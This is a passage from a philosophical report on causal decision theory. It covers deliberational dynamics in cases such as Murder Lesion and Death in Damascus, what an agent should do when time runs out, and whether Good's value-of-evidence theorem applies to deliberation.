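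Large steps can cause chaos as well as a regular swing. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* concerns people who repeatedly choose between two resources, such as roads, that get worse as more people use them. Shooting in Murder Lesion likewise gets worse as the agent grows more confident that she will shoot. In the two-resource game, a large enough learning rate, which determines the size of each adjustment, leads to chaos in all but exceptional cases. Behaviour can become predictable again if the players give less weight to past experience, but with enough discounting it settles into a cycle between two points, rather than equilibrium, from almost every starting point. The players learn over repeated rounds and do not follow Joyce's rule, so the thresholds do not carry over to Murder Lesion.

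### Continuous deliberation

An agent who changed her credences continuously would not swing back and forth in Murder Lesion. To do so, she would have to pass through a credence of 9/28 that she will shoot. At that point the two acts have equal expected utility, so a rule that seeks the good would not change her credence. An agent who revises in steps can skip over 9/28 and keep swinging.

In the law of motion that Huttegger takes from Skyrms, an act credence changes at a rate proportional to the act's lead in expected utility. Huttegger uses it mainly to study evidential decision theory, but it works equally well with causal expected utility. Applied to Murder Lesion with the free method, it gives

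dx/dt = c · U(shoot) = c · (1400/57) · (9/28 − x),

where c sets the speed of deliberation. The solution is exponential decay. Shooting's lead at time t is 2e^(−24.6ct), so it halves over every equal stretch of time and never reaches zero. The agent has avoided the swings, but she still finds shooting ahead whenever she stops.

The deliberator could reach equilibrium in a finite time if she moved towards the better act at a constant speed and stopped when the two acts were equally good. Her speed would then drop from a fixed value to zero, so the law governing her deliberation would be discontinuous. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, assumes continuous change to engage with Huttegger's account, and notes that Ellery Eells and others developed discontinuous versions.

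With three or more options, continuity no longer guarantees that deliberation settles. Suppose an agent plays rock, paper, scissors against a machine that has already predicted her move and will play the same one. She is certain that the prediction is right, so her credence that the machine will play rock equals her credence that she will. A win is worth 1 to her, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If she leans towards rock, paper looks best. As she shifts towards paper, scissors looks best, and after that rock again.

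There is an equilibrium at one third for each move, but whether she reaches it depends on her rule. Under the continuous form of the Darwin rule, each credence grows in proportion to its size and to the act's advantage over the status quo. In this game the status quo is always worth 0, so the proportional growth rates are just the utilities of the three acts:

- rock: P(scissors) − P(paper)
- paper: P(rock) − P(scissors)
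- scissors: P(paper) − P(rock)

These rates add up to zero, so the product of the three credences never changes. At equilibrium the product is 1/27, or about 0.037, which is its maximum. If she starts with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the product stays at 0.030, so she circles the equilibrium forever. The move that looks best when she stops depends on where she is in the circle.

The continuous form of the Nash rule, by contrast, does take her to the equilibrium.

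### Small changes to the problem

The circling also depends on a tie being worth exactly 0. If a tie is worth −0.01, the agent spirals slowly inwards under the continuous Darwin rule and approaches a probability of one third for each move. If it is worth +0.01, she spirals outwards, and her swings between the three moves become more extreme.

Mathematicians call a system structurally stable when sufficiently small changes to its equations don't alter the kind of behaviour it shows. Murder Lesion is structurally stable under the continuous rule. If the payoff for missing were −30.01, the equilibrium would shift slightly, but deliberation would still lead to it.

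Skyrms discussed structural stability in his 1990 book. Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, apply the idea to disputes about what causal decision theory recommends. They distinguish decision instability from structural instability, in which the description of a problem leaves some qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined. They contend that the two kinds of instability together undermine an argument against causal decision theory that Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden based on a decision problem.

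Their diagnosis matters to anyone using a simulated deliberation to work out what causal decision theory recommends. No real agent knows her utilities exactly. If a difference of a hundredth of a unit in her utilities determines whether her credences converge or diverge, her sequence of evaluations reflects the rounding in her figures as much as her beliefs and values.

With four options, continuous deliberation can be chaotic. In *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium* (1992), Skyrms gave numerical evidence of a "strange attractor" in a four-strategy model of evolution. The population's mix of strategies stays within a bounded region but follows a very complicated path through it. The model's equations are the continuous form of the Darwin rule, with population shares in place of act credences.

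Skyrms's example can be turned into a decision problem in which an agent faces a perfect predictor and has four acts, one for each strategy in his game. The utility of act A when the predictor has foreseen act B is the payoff that A's strategy gets against B's. If the agent keeps her conditional credences fixed, her act credences obey the same equations as the population's shares and are just as erratic. An equilibrium still exists, by the theorem that Arntzenius uses, but she would not find it by deliberating in this way.

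### Starting points that lead to different ends

In Murder Lesion, the agent's initial credences affect the advice she gets along the way but not the equilibrium she approaches. In a game from Harper's paper, they affect the equilibrium too. One player, Row, can end the game at once with move A, for a payoff of 0.6. Otherwise he plays L or R, and a second player, Column, replies with l or r without having seen which he played. L gives Row 1 if Column replies l and 0 if she replies r. R gives him 0.8 if she replies l and 0.2 if she replies r. Column does better if she matches l with L and r with R.

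Suppose both players start out evenly divided among their options. L and R are worth 0.5 each to Row, and A is worth 0.6. Under the Darwin rule, his credence in A rises from 0.333 to 0.375, while his credences in L and R each fall to 0.3125. Because L and R stay equally likely, Column never gets a reason to prefer either reply and remains evenly divided, while Row grows more confident that he will choose A. The players end in an equilibrium worth 0.6 to Row.

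Harper argues that rational players would reach L followed by l, which gives Row a payoff of 1. Row cannot stick with R, because Column would answer it with r and leave him with 0.2, less than he could have had from A. If Column gets to reply, she should therefore infer that he played L. On this argument, the Darwin rule is slow from the even starting point and also leads to the wrong outcome, so extra time would not help.

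A rule that Skyrms proposed in 1991 has the same problem. It treats each round of deliberation as an experiment, counts the act that came out best as one observation of that act, and sets the credences by the frequencies so far. If the players start with even credences, they again end at A. But if L starts out even slightly more likely than R, reply l comes out best for Column in every round. Her credence in l soon passes 0.6, at which point L becomes better for Row than A, and they finish at L and l. Harper concludes that the dynamics needs additional constraints on reasonable starting credences. Those constraints would have to come from reasoning about the game, which is what deliberation was supposed to do.

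### An option that leads early and then drops out

The agent in Murder Lesion could at least say that whichever act was ahead when she stopped was one that equilibrium also permits. That isn't always so. Return to the man in Damascus, and suppose that Death predicts his choice between the two cities perfectly. Write A for riding to Aleppo and D for staying in Damascus, and add a third option, C, which tells him nothing about the book: given that he takes C, he thinks it equally likely that the book lists either city. The payoffs are these:

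| Option | Book lists Aleppo | Book lists Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
| C | 11 | −5 |

He starts with credences of 0.85 in A, 0.05 in D and 0.10 in C. His credence that the book lists Aleppo is 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.90. A is therefore worth 1, D is worth 9 and C is worth 11 × 0.90 − 5 × 0.10 = 9.4, so C is ahead.

If he revises by the Darwin rule, again counting the worst outcome as zero, his deliberation goes like this:

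| Evaluation | Credence in A | Credence in D | Credence in C | Credence that the book lists Aleppo | U(A) | U(D) | U(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.96 | 8.04 | 7.86 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.91 | 7.09 | 6.34 |
| Fifth | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 4.01 | 5.99 | 4.58 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

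C is best only while his credence that the book lists Aleppo is above 5/6. One revision takes it below that, and D is ahead from the second evaluation onwards. In the problem's only equilibrium, A and D are worth 5 each, C is worth 3, and his credence in C is zero. If he stops after one evaluation and does what looks best, he chooses C, which the equilibrium view excludes.

Smaller steps would not remove the difficulty. His credence that the book lists Aleppo starts at 0.90, and with smaller steps it would take longer to fall to 5/6, so C would be ahead in more of his early evaluations.

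His credence that he will take C also keeps rising after C is no longer the best option. It goes from 0.10 to 0.37 by the fifth evaluation because C is still better than the status quo, which his high credence in A lowers. His credence in C starts to fall only when the status quo has caught up with C. A is never ahead of both other options at any stage he can reach, and it is the worst of the three in each of the first five evaluations, but it is one of the two options he may pick in equilibrium.

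## What to do when time runs out

The man who chose C after one evaluation did what looked best given his credences, though further thought would have led him to drop it. Causal decision theorists disagree about whether such a choice is rational. The agent in Murder Lesion can face the same difficulty. Suppose the despot will walk out of range in a few seconds, so she can revise her credences two or three times at most. If she is still undecided when he has gone, she will have refrained from shooting him.

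### Acting on the credences she has

Armendt holds that the agent should do whatever has the highest causal expected utility given her credences when she stops deliberating. He calls this unadorned causal decision theory, because it adds no condition about reaching equilibrium. The rule is the same whether she stops because she is tired, has other things to do, runs out of time or has reached equilibrium. At equilibrium she has to break a tie, but before that one act usually has a higher expected utility than the others. If her credence that she will shoot starts at 0.24 and she revises by Joyce's rule, she should shoot, whether she has made no revisions or twenty.

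Joyce had rejected a similar principle, called Current Opinion Fixes Action, which requires an agent at any time to perform an act that maximizes causal expected utility on her credences at that time. Armendt's claim is slightly weaker. He thinks causal decision theory ranks her acts at each moment, but a further principle determines whether she should act then. An agent with an hour to spare who shoots at once may be wrong to stop deliberating so soon, but she has still chosen the right act for the credences she had.

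Armendt argues against requiring equilibrium on the grounds that it is an idealization to suppose an agent gives up nothing by deliberating, if only because she could use the time for something else. When she does give something up, he argues, she can be rational to stop early and take the act she then ranks highest, even though this is "contrary to the letter" of the equilibrium views. He adds that no theory will require her to keep deliberating no matter what she gives up. This shows that she may stop, but it doesn't by itself show that she should then trust her current ranking. For that, Armendt relies on the principle that a rational choice uses all the relevant beliefs the agent has when she makes it.

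He also quotes Skyrms in support. Skyrms grants that the utilities an agent has just calculated may differ from those at "the moment of truth", but calls the calculated ones "in a sense" her best estimate. Without special knowledge, Skyrms says, an agent who has to act before reaching equilibrium is no more likely to make a worse response than a better one.

Under Joyce's rule, this works well enough in Murder Lesion. The agent calculates a lead of 2 for shooting and revises her credences, after which a second calculation would give a lead of 1.71. Her estimate was too high, but it ranked the acts correctly. Under the faster rule, which raises the ratio of utilities to the eighth power, she also calculates a lead of 2 for shooting, but after she revises her credences, refraining leads by 0.61. Each later revision also reverses the ranking she has just calculated. If she has noticed this pattern,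 she has the special knowledge that Skyrms set aside.

Armendt's rule uses the credences she holds when deliberation ends. If she has made that one revision, she should refrain, although her only calculation favoured shooting. To know that she should refrain, she needs either another calculation or some knowledge of how her deliberation tends to go. So the rule can correctly classify her choice without giving her a way to make it.

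### The intuition against shooting

Egan and the people he asked thought shooting was plainly irrational. Armendt attributes this intuition to a single step of deliberation. Someone who imagines preferring to shoot realizes that she probably has the lesion, and refraining then looks better. If she took another step, she would realize that a person who refrains probably lacks the lesion, and shooting would look better again. Armendt objects that Egan gives no reason to stop after the first step.

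Armendt's own recommendation can depend on when the agent stops deliberating, but this objection doesn't apply to it, because the despot's departure gives her a reason to stop that is unrelated to which act she would like to justify. Egan's intuition, by contrast, was supposed to hold for an agent with no deadline. The time of the despot's departure is still arbitrary in another sense, since it has no bearing on whether she would hit him.

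Joyce suspects the intuition comes partly from the way people treat losses and from the wording of the case, in which refraining preserves the status quo. Risk aversion is another possible source. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) uses it to explain several intuitions that seem to count against causal decision theory. The paper adopts Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, in which an option's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each successive possible gain in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well.

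If that function is the square of the probability, an agent with a credence of 0.2 in the lesion values shooting at −30 + 40 × 0.8² = −4.4. Before any deliberation, then, she already prefers to refrain. Solomon takes no position on whether this attitude to risk is rational. Even if it is, it only moves the point of balance in Murder Lesion, because she would prefer to shoot once her credence in the lesion fell below about 0.13.

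### Starting credences and deadlines

Under unadorned causal decision theory, the right act can differ for two agents who have the same values and know the same statistics. By Joyce's rule, an agent whose credence in shooting starts at 0.24 should shoot whenever her time runs out, and one who starts at 0.5 should refrain. Armendt accepts that no single act is right for every deliberator. The first agent gives the lesion a credence of 0.20 and the second 0.36, and people who disagree about a relevant fact can rationally act differently.

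Uncomfortably, they disagree about the lesion only because they disagree about what they will do. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, makes a similar complaint about a traveller whose fairy godmother has left her a cake in Aleppo or Damascus, whichever city she predicted the traveller would go to. With the reliabilities he assumes, Aleppo has the higher causal expected utility when the traveller's credence that she will go there is above 0.8, and Damascus has the higher when it is below 0.8. If she starts at 0.9 and decides on Damascus, her decision is irrational on the credences she had when she made it. But once she has decided, she ought to go to Damascus.

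Gallow argues that the agent may change her credence simply by forming an intention, so it should have been permissible all along to form the intention and then go to Damascus. A defender of the unadorned view can answer that the two verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different times and different credences. But the view still has the strange implication that, in Murder Lesion, an agent with a second left could make either shooting or refraining the better act by leaning towards the other.

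Deliberating to equilibrium removes the dependence on starting credences in Murder Lesion, which has only one equilibrium. In the cake problem, the traveller's starting credences still determine which city they become certain about through gradual deliberation.

A related worry is that whoever sets the deadline can also control the choice, though only if the ranking of the options changes during deliberation. Suppose the despot's bodyguard knows the agent's credences and her rule, and can force her to decide at any moment. If she uses the faster rule, he can make her refrain by forcing a decision after one revision or three. If she uses Joyce's rule and starts at 0.24, he can't change her choice, because shooting is ahead at every stage.

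The bodyguard may not pose a special problem, since interrupting any inquiry can affect its result. But someone who interrupts an ordinary inquiry usually doesn't know what evidence would have come next, whereas the bodyguard can work out the whole sequence before the agent begins, because all of the agent's new evidence comes from her own calculations.

### Which view is orthodox?

Part of the dispute is about what causal decision theory has traditionally said. In his 2021 blog post *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz objected to calling "orthodox" the view that an agent should maximize causal expected utility on the credences she had before deliberating. He knew of nobody who had defended it, and suggested "strawman CDT" as one of several better names.

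Gallow replied in a comment on Schwarz's post that by "orthodox" he meant the view that an option is permissible at a time if and only if it maximizes causal expected utility on the agent's credences at that time. This applies whether she has yet to deliberate, is deliberating or has finished. He cited Armendt as one defender of this view. On the deliberational view, an option's permissibility depends on its utility in equilibrium, so an agent outside equilibrium can't infer that an act is permissible from the fact that it is currently best. Gallow had also heard people defend the version based on initial credences, but only in conversation.

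Schwarz largely agreed, but added that what is permissible at a time matters in practice only if the agent chooses at that time. He would state the orthodox view as a condition on her credences at the end of deliberation. For an agent who stops early, that seems the same as Armendt's rule.

Schwarz and Armendt still differ over when deliberation ends. Schwarz assumes that only ratifiable acts are permissible. Suppose the agent in Murder Lesion has just found that shooting has an expected utility 2 higher than refraining. Armendt would have her shoot. But once she has settled on shooting, her credence in the lesion rises to two thirds, and refraining is ahead by 16.7. If these credences are the ones that matter, shooting is not ratifiable, and refraining fails a similar test. Armendt knows that an agent who stops early may foresee regretting her choice. He replies, in agreement with Joyce,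 that she would face this regret with either act, and that her current utilities already express what she has reason to do.

### When further information is no longer free

If the agent would lose her shot by revising again, the result of that revision is not freely available, so Joyce's principle of Full Information no longer forbids her to act. Armendt thinks Joyce would accept this. He suggests treating truncated choices as exceptions to Joyce's account, which concerns more idealized agents, rather than as objections to it. Solomon, who favours deliberating to equilibrium, limits his account in the same way by assuming that nothing external will force a choice and that the agent loses nothing by deliberating further.

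If Full Information no longer applies, the agent is still guided by Joyce's other principle, Current Evaluation, under which she evaluates shooting at 2 and refraining at 0. She can now act on that evaluation, so she should shoot. Joyce and Armendt then recommend the same act to anyone who has really run out of time, but they still disagree about someone who stops early for no reason. Joyce thinks she acted on evaluations she wasn't entitled to act on, while Armendt thinks she chose correctly, even if her haste can be criticized.

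Joyce requires her to be highly confident that she will do what she judges best, and this requirement might distinguish the two even at the deadline. At the start she judges shooting best but is 76 per cent confident that she won't shoot. The requirement concerns how her beliefs fit together, so it doesn't obviously stop applying when evidence becomes hard to get.

But she can't meet this demand by the deadline. If she became nearly certain that she will shoot and updated her credence in the lesion to match, refraining would have a much higher expected utility. If she didn't update that credence, she would be ignoring the evidence that makes the problem unstable. So we must either waive the demand, as Armendt advises, or accept that she has no permissible act.

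### What she would endorse at equilibrium

On another reading of Joyce, the deadline makes no difference. According to Armendt, Joyce would say that whatever causal decision theory endorses at equilibrium, it endorses throughout deliberation. Since shooting and refraining have equal expected utility at equilibrium, the agent may do either at any point in her deliberation. Agents who start at 0.24 and 0.5 get the same advice, and the bodyguard can't change which acts are permissible by forcing an early decision.

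This would permit her to refrain even though, by her own figures, shooting is ahead by 2. She can defend refraining if she knows that further deliberation would eliminate that lead. In Murder Lesion she can discover whether it would by solving one simple equation. But if she has time to solve it and to see that deliberation would lead to the solution, she can adopt the equilibrium credence at once, so she no longer has to act before reaching equilibrium.

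If she can't find the equilibrium, she can't apply the standard she is supposed to meet. The case of the man with option C shows how serious this is, since he can't tell from his first evaluation that the equilibrium excludes C. Armendt makes the general point that finding the equilibrium is very hard when the payoffs and probabilities stand in no simple numerical relation.

An observer who knows the equilibrium could still use it to judge the man's choice and call C a mistake. That is a coherent use of a decision theory, but it doesn't help the man choose at dawn. Armendt himself distinguishes between explaining why an act is worth choosing and helping someone choose.

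### Forbidding every act, or giving no verdict

Joyce's wording suggests a harsher answer. He says that the agent in Murder Lesion can't rationally choose either act relative to her initial beliefs. If she must act on those beliefs, then whatever she does is irrational. The same follows if only ratifiable acts are permissible, a maxim that Joyce attributes to Harper, Weirich and Jordan Howard Sobel. In 1985, Weirich also considered the idea that causal decision theory applies at each moment of deliberation, but he rejected it, too quickly in Armendt's opinion.

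Schwarz considers what to say when a problem has no equilibrium at all, and his options carry over to an agent who can't reach the one that exists:

- Every act is forbidden, and she is in a rational dilemma.
- The requirements don't apply, so no act is either forbidden or permitted.
- It is indeterminate which acts are permitted.
- A backup rule determines which acts are permitted.

Schwarz isn't sure which answer is right, but he is reluctant to leave these cases out of decision theory, because he wants it to provide instructions for building an ideal agent and to cover as many cases as possible. The first three answers also face another objection. Suppose the agent has a third option, throwing down the gun and surrendering, which is worth −50 whether or not she has the lesion. Shooting is worth at least −30 in every state and refraining is worth 0, so surrender is the worst option. But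 if every act is forbidden when time runs out, or none has any status, surrender is no worse than the others. A usable answer has to preserve at least that comparison, so it needs a backup rule, such as maximizing expected utility on her current credences.

Schwarz's examples also cast doubt on whether equilibrium is always worth reaching. He treats indecision as a state of mind that eventually causes one act or another. Suppose Death can foresee which city an undecided man will end up in. If the man remains evenly undecided, he is certain to die, but given his credences, going straight to either city would give him an even chance of surviving. Indecision is therefore unstable, and so is deciding on either city.

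One could avoid this by treating equilibrium as a set of credences about what one will do, with no further process that Death could predict. Schwarz then imagines that Death predicts the man's choices with only 60 per cent accuracy, but that Death's sister will kill him if he finishes deliberating unsure of what he will do. He would seem to do better by just picking a city than by deliberating until he is unsure.

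Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, raises a related problem for Arntzenius, who treats having the equilibrium credences as a decision in its own right. Plommer argues that this decision is not always worth the average of the acts' utilities. In Murder Lesion, the agent's equilibrium credence that she will shoot is 9/28. Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so her credence that she will shoot and miss is 0.214, and her credence that she will shoot and hit is 0.107. Together these prospects are worth 0.214 × (−30) + 0.107 × 10, or about −5.4. Given the same credences, deciding outright to shoot and deciding outright to refrain are each worth 0.

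By that calculation, she would prefer either act to the mixed decision as soon as she had made it. So an agent who runs out of time has not missed a decision she could have been content with. This argument has less force against Joyce, because he uses equilibrium to correct the agent's beliefs and then lets her choose any act that is best given the corrected beliefs. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's account for that reason.

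### Comparing the acts without revising

A backup rule need not use the agent's act credences at all. Gallow proposes that she ask, for each of two acts, how much better or worse than the alternative it would be if she chose it. Write U(B | A) for the causal expected utility of B on the supposition that she does A. She should then prefer A to B if

U(A | A) − U(B | A) > U(B | B) − U(A | B).

If she decides to shoot, her credence in the lesion is 2/3, and shooting is worth 16.7 less than refraining (10 − 40 × 2/3 = −16.7). If she decides to refrain, her credence in the lesion is 1/19, and refraining is worth 7.9 less than shooting. Neither act is ratifiable, but refraining falls short by less, so she should refrain. Gallow reports that David James Barnett reaches the same result for choices between two acts in *Graded Ratifiability*.

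Gallow's proposal suits an agent who is short of time, because she needs only two conditional credences and a few lines of arithmetic. Once she has finished, the bodyguard gains nothing by interrupting her. But Gallow proposes it because he finds it disturbing that the instability of causal decision theory is entirely predictable. The agent can know before she decides what she would learn by deciding to shoot, so he thinks she should already take it into account.

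Joyce argues that ordinary causal expected utility already accounts for the prospect of regret, so giving it any further weight would count it twice. The utility of shooting is the average of its value conditional on shooting, −16.7, and its value conditional on refraining, 7.9, weighted by the agent's credences that she will do each. When her credence that she will shoot is 0.24, the average is 2. At equilibrium, where her credences are 9/28 and 19/28, it is 0.

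When there are only two acts, the two approaches differ only in their weights. Gallow's comparison gives the conditional figures equal weight, so it always favours the act that would have the higher causal expected utility if the agent's credence in each act were 0.5. In Murder Lesion, that puts refraining ahead by 4.39, just as for the agent who starts at 0.5. Because the weights are fixed in advance, the result doesn't depend on the agent's actual starting credences. This seems fair if her inclinations only reflect a passing mood, but if they are evidence about the lesion, as the example supposes, the rule leaves out evidence she has.

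The rule also doesn't consistently support the intuition that shooting is irrational. In the version of the case that Armendt takes from Egan, shooting and missing is worth −10. With that payoff and Joyce's statistics, shooting is worse than refraining by 3.3 if she decides to shoot, and refraining is worse than shooting by 8.9 if she decides to refrain, so under the rule she should shoot.

The rule's verdict can still depend on how she should revise her credences, which is disputed. Its independence from her act credences assumes that her credence in the lesion given each act stays fixed. Under Joyce's "constrained" method, those conditional credences vary with her credence that she will shoot. If that credence were 0.15, her credence in the lesion given that she shoots would be only 0.38. Shooting would then fall short by 5.2 and refraining by 9.3, so the rule would favour shooting.

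### More than two acts

With three or more acts, comparisons in pairs can produce a circle. For the man with option C, the figures are as follows:

| Comparison | Shortfall or advantage of the first, if chosen | Shortfall or advantage of the second, if chosen | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | −10 | −10 | Neither |
| C and A | −2 | −11 | C, by 9 |
| D and C | 5 | −2 | D, by 7 |

The man should prefer D to C and C to A, but be indifferent between A and D. According to Gallow, Barnett accepts that his theory sometimes leads to cyclic preferences. Gallow thinks such preferences are irrational and adds a procedure for breaking the cycle, modelled on a voting method. The man lists his preferences from strongest to weakest and goes down the list, striking out any that would complete a cycle with those above it. He keeps his preferences for C over A and for D over C, and strikes out his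 indifference between A and D, so he should stay in Damascus.

This takes three comparisons and no revisions, and it rules out C, which looked best in the man's first evaluation. But it also ranks D above A, though the two are equally good in equilibrium. It breaks the tie only because C would be much better than A if the book listed Aleppo, and much worse than D if it listed Damascus. A defender of the equilibrium view would object that an option he won't take shouldn't affect how the remaining two are ranked.

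The procedure can also favour an unratifiable act over a ratifiable one. Schwarz describes a traveller choosing among Aleppo, Damascus and Homs after the god Dionysos has predicted where she will go. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting in the city he predicted, which lowers her payoff by 1 if she goes there. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that makes going to either of the other cities worth −25. She will be tortured if she goes to Homs, whatever he predicted, and going there is worth −20 if he predicted it and −10 if he didn't.

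Going to Homs is the only ratifiable act. Schwarz finds it crazy at first sight, but wonders whether one should defend it as causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On Gallow's comparison, with reliable predictions, Homs is better than Aleppo by 5 if she chooses Homs, but Aleppo is better than Homs by 9 if she chooses Aleppo, so she should avoid Homs. In his comment, Gallow adds that if the gas made the other cities worth −30, Homs would be better than Aleppo by 10 if she chose Homs, and she should go there.

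Gallow's rule has a more serious drawback in some unusual problems, where it recommends an act that is certain to be worse than another available act. In one, which he takes from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent points at one of two boxes and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected the agent not to choose. Her predictions are perfect if the agent points with the left hand and no better than chance if the agent points with the right, but using the right hand costs a small fee. Whichever box has the money, pointing at a given box with the left hand therefore pays slightly more than pointing at it with the right, yet Gallow's rule favours the right hand.

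He considers this the intuitive answer, and notes that an agent who used her left hand would be certain that pointing at the other box would have been better. But the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that doing so pays more whatever the predictor has done. A causal decision theorist who adopts Gallow's rule for emergencies has to explain why that argument can fail here if it is decisive in Newcomb's problem.

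## When further deliberation is worth its cost

Until dawn, the man in Damascus can keep thinking instead of riding or staying. In a footnote, Armendt suggests that the man's problem is part of a larger one, in which he repeatedly compares riding, staying, and seeking more information before he acts. Armendt says that seeking more information is rational when the expected utility of further deliberation and its outcome is at least as high as that of acting now. He doesn't develop the idea, but refers to a chapter by Skyrms on the value of knowledge.

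Skyrms starts from a theorem that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. The theorem is about ordinary evidence. If it also covered what an agent learns from her own deliberation, she could deliberate to equilibrium without lowering her expected utility whenever the steps were free. If the steps had a cost, she could weigh it against the gain she expected.

### Good's theorem

In a theorem published in 1967, I. J. Good showed that an agent who can learn something before she chooses, without giving up anything of value, should expect to do at least as well by learning it first. She should expect to do better if there is some chance that it will change her choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson with anticipating the theorem.

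Suppose the agent in Murder Lesion can have a free brain scan that shows for certain whether she has the lesion. Without the scan, her best act is to shoot, which has an expected utility of 2. With it, she will shoot if the scan is clear and refrain if it isn't, so her expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

For the general proof, let e stand for a possible result, and U(A | e) for the causal expected utility of act A once she has learned e. If she chooses now, she must take the same act whatever the result would have been, so the most she can expect is

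max over A of [Σ P(e) · U(A | e)].

If she learns the result first, she can take a different act for each result, and she can expect

Σ P(e) · [max over A of U(A | e)].

The second quantity can't be smaller, because no act is worth more, given a result, than the best act given that result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set one tax regime for the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state does at least as well in each state, and therefore overall.

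The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. Looking is free. Ahmed and Salow take this to exclude costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money.
2. Looking doesn't change the relevant facts, or what the agent's acts would achieve. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
3. The agent is certain that she will revise her credences correctly and then take the best act.
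4. The possible results exclude one another, and she will learn exactly which one is true.

Real deliberators have trouble meeting the third and fourth assumptions even when the evidence comes from outside. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that an agent who isn't certain she will update correctly can be rationally required to refuse free information. If the agent with the scan has a probability r of misreading it and doing the opposite of what it warrants, she can expect 8 − 14r, which is less than 2 when r is above 3/7. Someone who often makes arithmetic mistakes has a similar reason to avoid another round of calculation.

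Ahmed and Salow's counterexample to the fourth assumption uses an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. An agent who glances at it learns the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and lose. If the number is even, she will lose a similar bet on odd, so she does better not to look. An agent who can read her own utilities only to within a margin of error might have the same problem.

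### When looking is itself evidence

Skyrms argues that Good's theorem also holds in causal decision theory, provided the evidence bears only on which state is actual and doesn't change the value or chance of any outcome in that state. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem will refuse an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, if the predictor is equally reliable about people who get this offer. She knows that she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and she regards that as a sign that the opaque box is empty.

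Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, doubts that causal decision theory avoids the problem so easily. In one of his cases, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If the predictor expected her not to look, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

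If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 to her. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw it, and will take the black box. Given her present credences, the black box is worth only 50 cents, so she prefers not to look. She is avoiding the effect that looking would have on her later choice, and the weather itself is irrelevant.

Maher had already shown, in *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory* (1990), that causal decision theory may recommend against free observations in cases of this sort, where the act of observing is evidence for something it doesn't cause. He adds that it never does so if the agent can control her future choices. Deliberating can also be evidence for something it doesn't cause. If Death predicts whether the man will keep thinking, then the man's decision to keep thinking gives him evidence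 about the book before he calculates anything.

### A shift in a known direction

The agent in Murder Lesion has a different problem, which arises even if nobody predicts whether she will deliberate. Before the free scan, she knows that her credence in the lesion will either rise to 1, with probability 0.2, or fall to 0, with probability 0.8. Her expected credence after the scan is therefore 0.2, the same as her present credence. Ordinary evidence always has this property. She may be sure that it will change her credence, but she can't expect it to raise or lower her credence on average.

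Skyrms generalizes this into what he calls condition (M): given that an agent's credence in a proposition will end up at r, her credence in it now should be r. He shows that Good's theorem holds without further information about how she learns, so it can apply to someone who learns only by thinking. But she must be uncertain beforehand what credence she will reach, because if she knew, she would already have it.

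Deliberation in Murder Lesion violates a condition of Good's theorem. If the agent deliberates to equilibrium, her credence that she has the lesion will rise from 0.20 to 0.25, and she can know this in advance. The theorem therefore gives her no reason to deliberate all the way to equilibrium.

A single calculation could still be justified if she didn't know how it would come out. Suppose she thought her credence in the lesion was equally likely to end at 0.05 or 0.35, which average to her current credence of 0.20. At 0.05 she would shoot, which would be worth 8, and at 0.35 she would refrain, which would be worth 0. She could therefore expect 4 from calculating first, instead of 2 from acting now. But she can think this only if she doesn't know that the problem has a single equilibrium.

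Skyrms also uses condition (M) to argue for small steps. A rule that makes the agent certain of whichever act currently looks better, and then certain of the other, violates the condition, because someone who thinks she may change her mind isn't certain. This is a better reason for small steps than wanting to avoid swings. However, the condition also counts against small steps that the agent can foresee, and under Joyce's rule she can work out every revision beforehand.

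### What a later choice is worth now

Even without Good's theorem, we can ask what the extra steps are worth. From here on, the calculations that use Joyce's numbers or option C are original to this report.

Suppose the agent could deliberate to equilibrium and then shoot with probability q, using a coin toss that is independent of the lesion. By her initial credences, this plan is worth 0.8 × 10q − 0.2 × 30q = 2q. Shooting now is worth 2, so deliberating further lowers her expected utility by 2(1 − q), even if the extra steps use no resources. By her equilibrium credences, shooting, refraining and tossing the coin are all worth 0, so she would judge that she would have lost nothing by stopping early. The extra steps therefore have no positive value by either set of credences.

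The coin may make the plan look better than it is. If the lesion affects how she picks at equilibrium, and two thirds of those who shoot still have it, the plan is worth q × (10 − 40 × 2/3), or −16.7q. For q = 9/28, this is −5.4, the same as the value of the mixed decision in Plommer's argument.

*Frustration and Delay* explains why causal decision theory should use the lower figure when the later pick is evidence about the lesion. In causal decision theory, an agent's options are the acts she can perform now, and her later acts are outcomes of what she does now. The theory therefore values these later acts by "their current news values", a phrase the paper quotes from Joyce.

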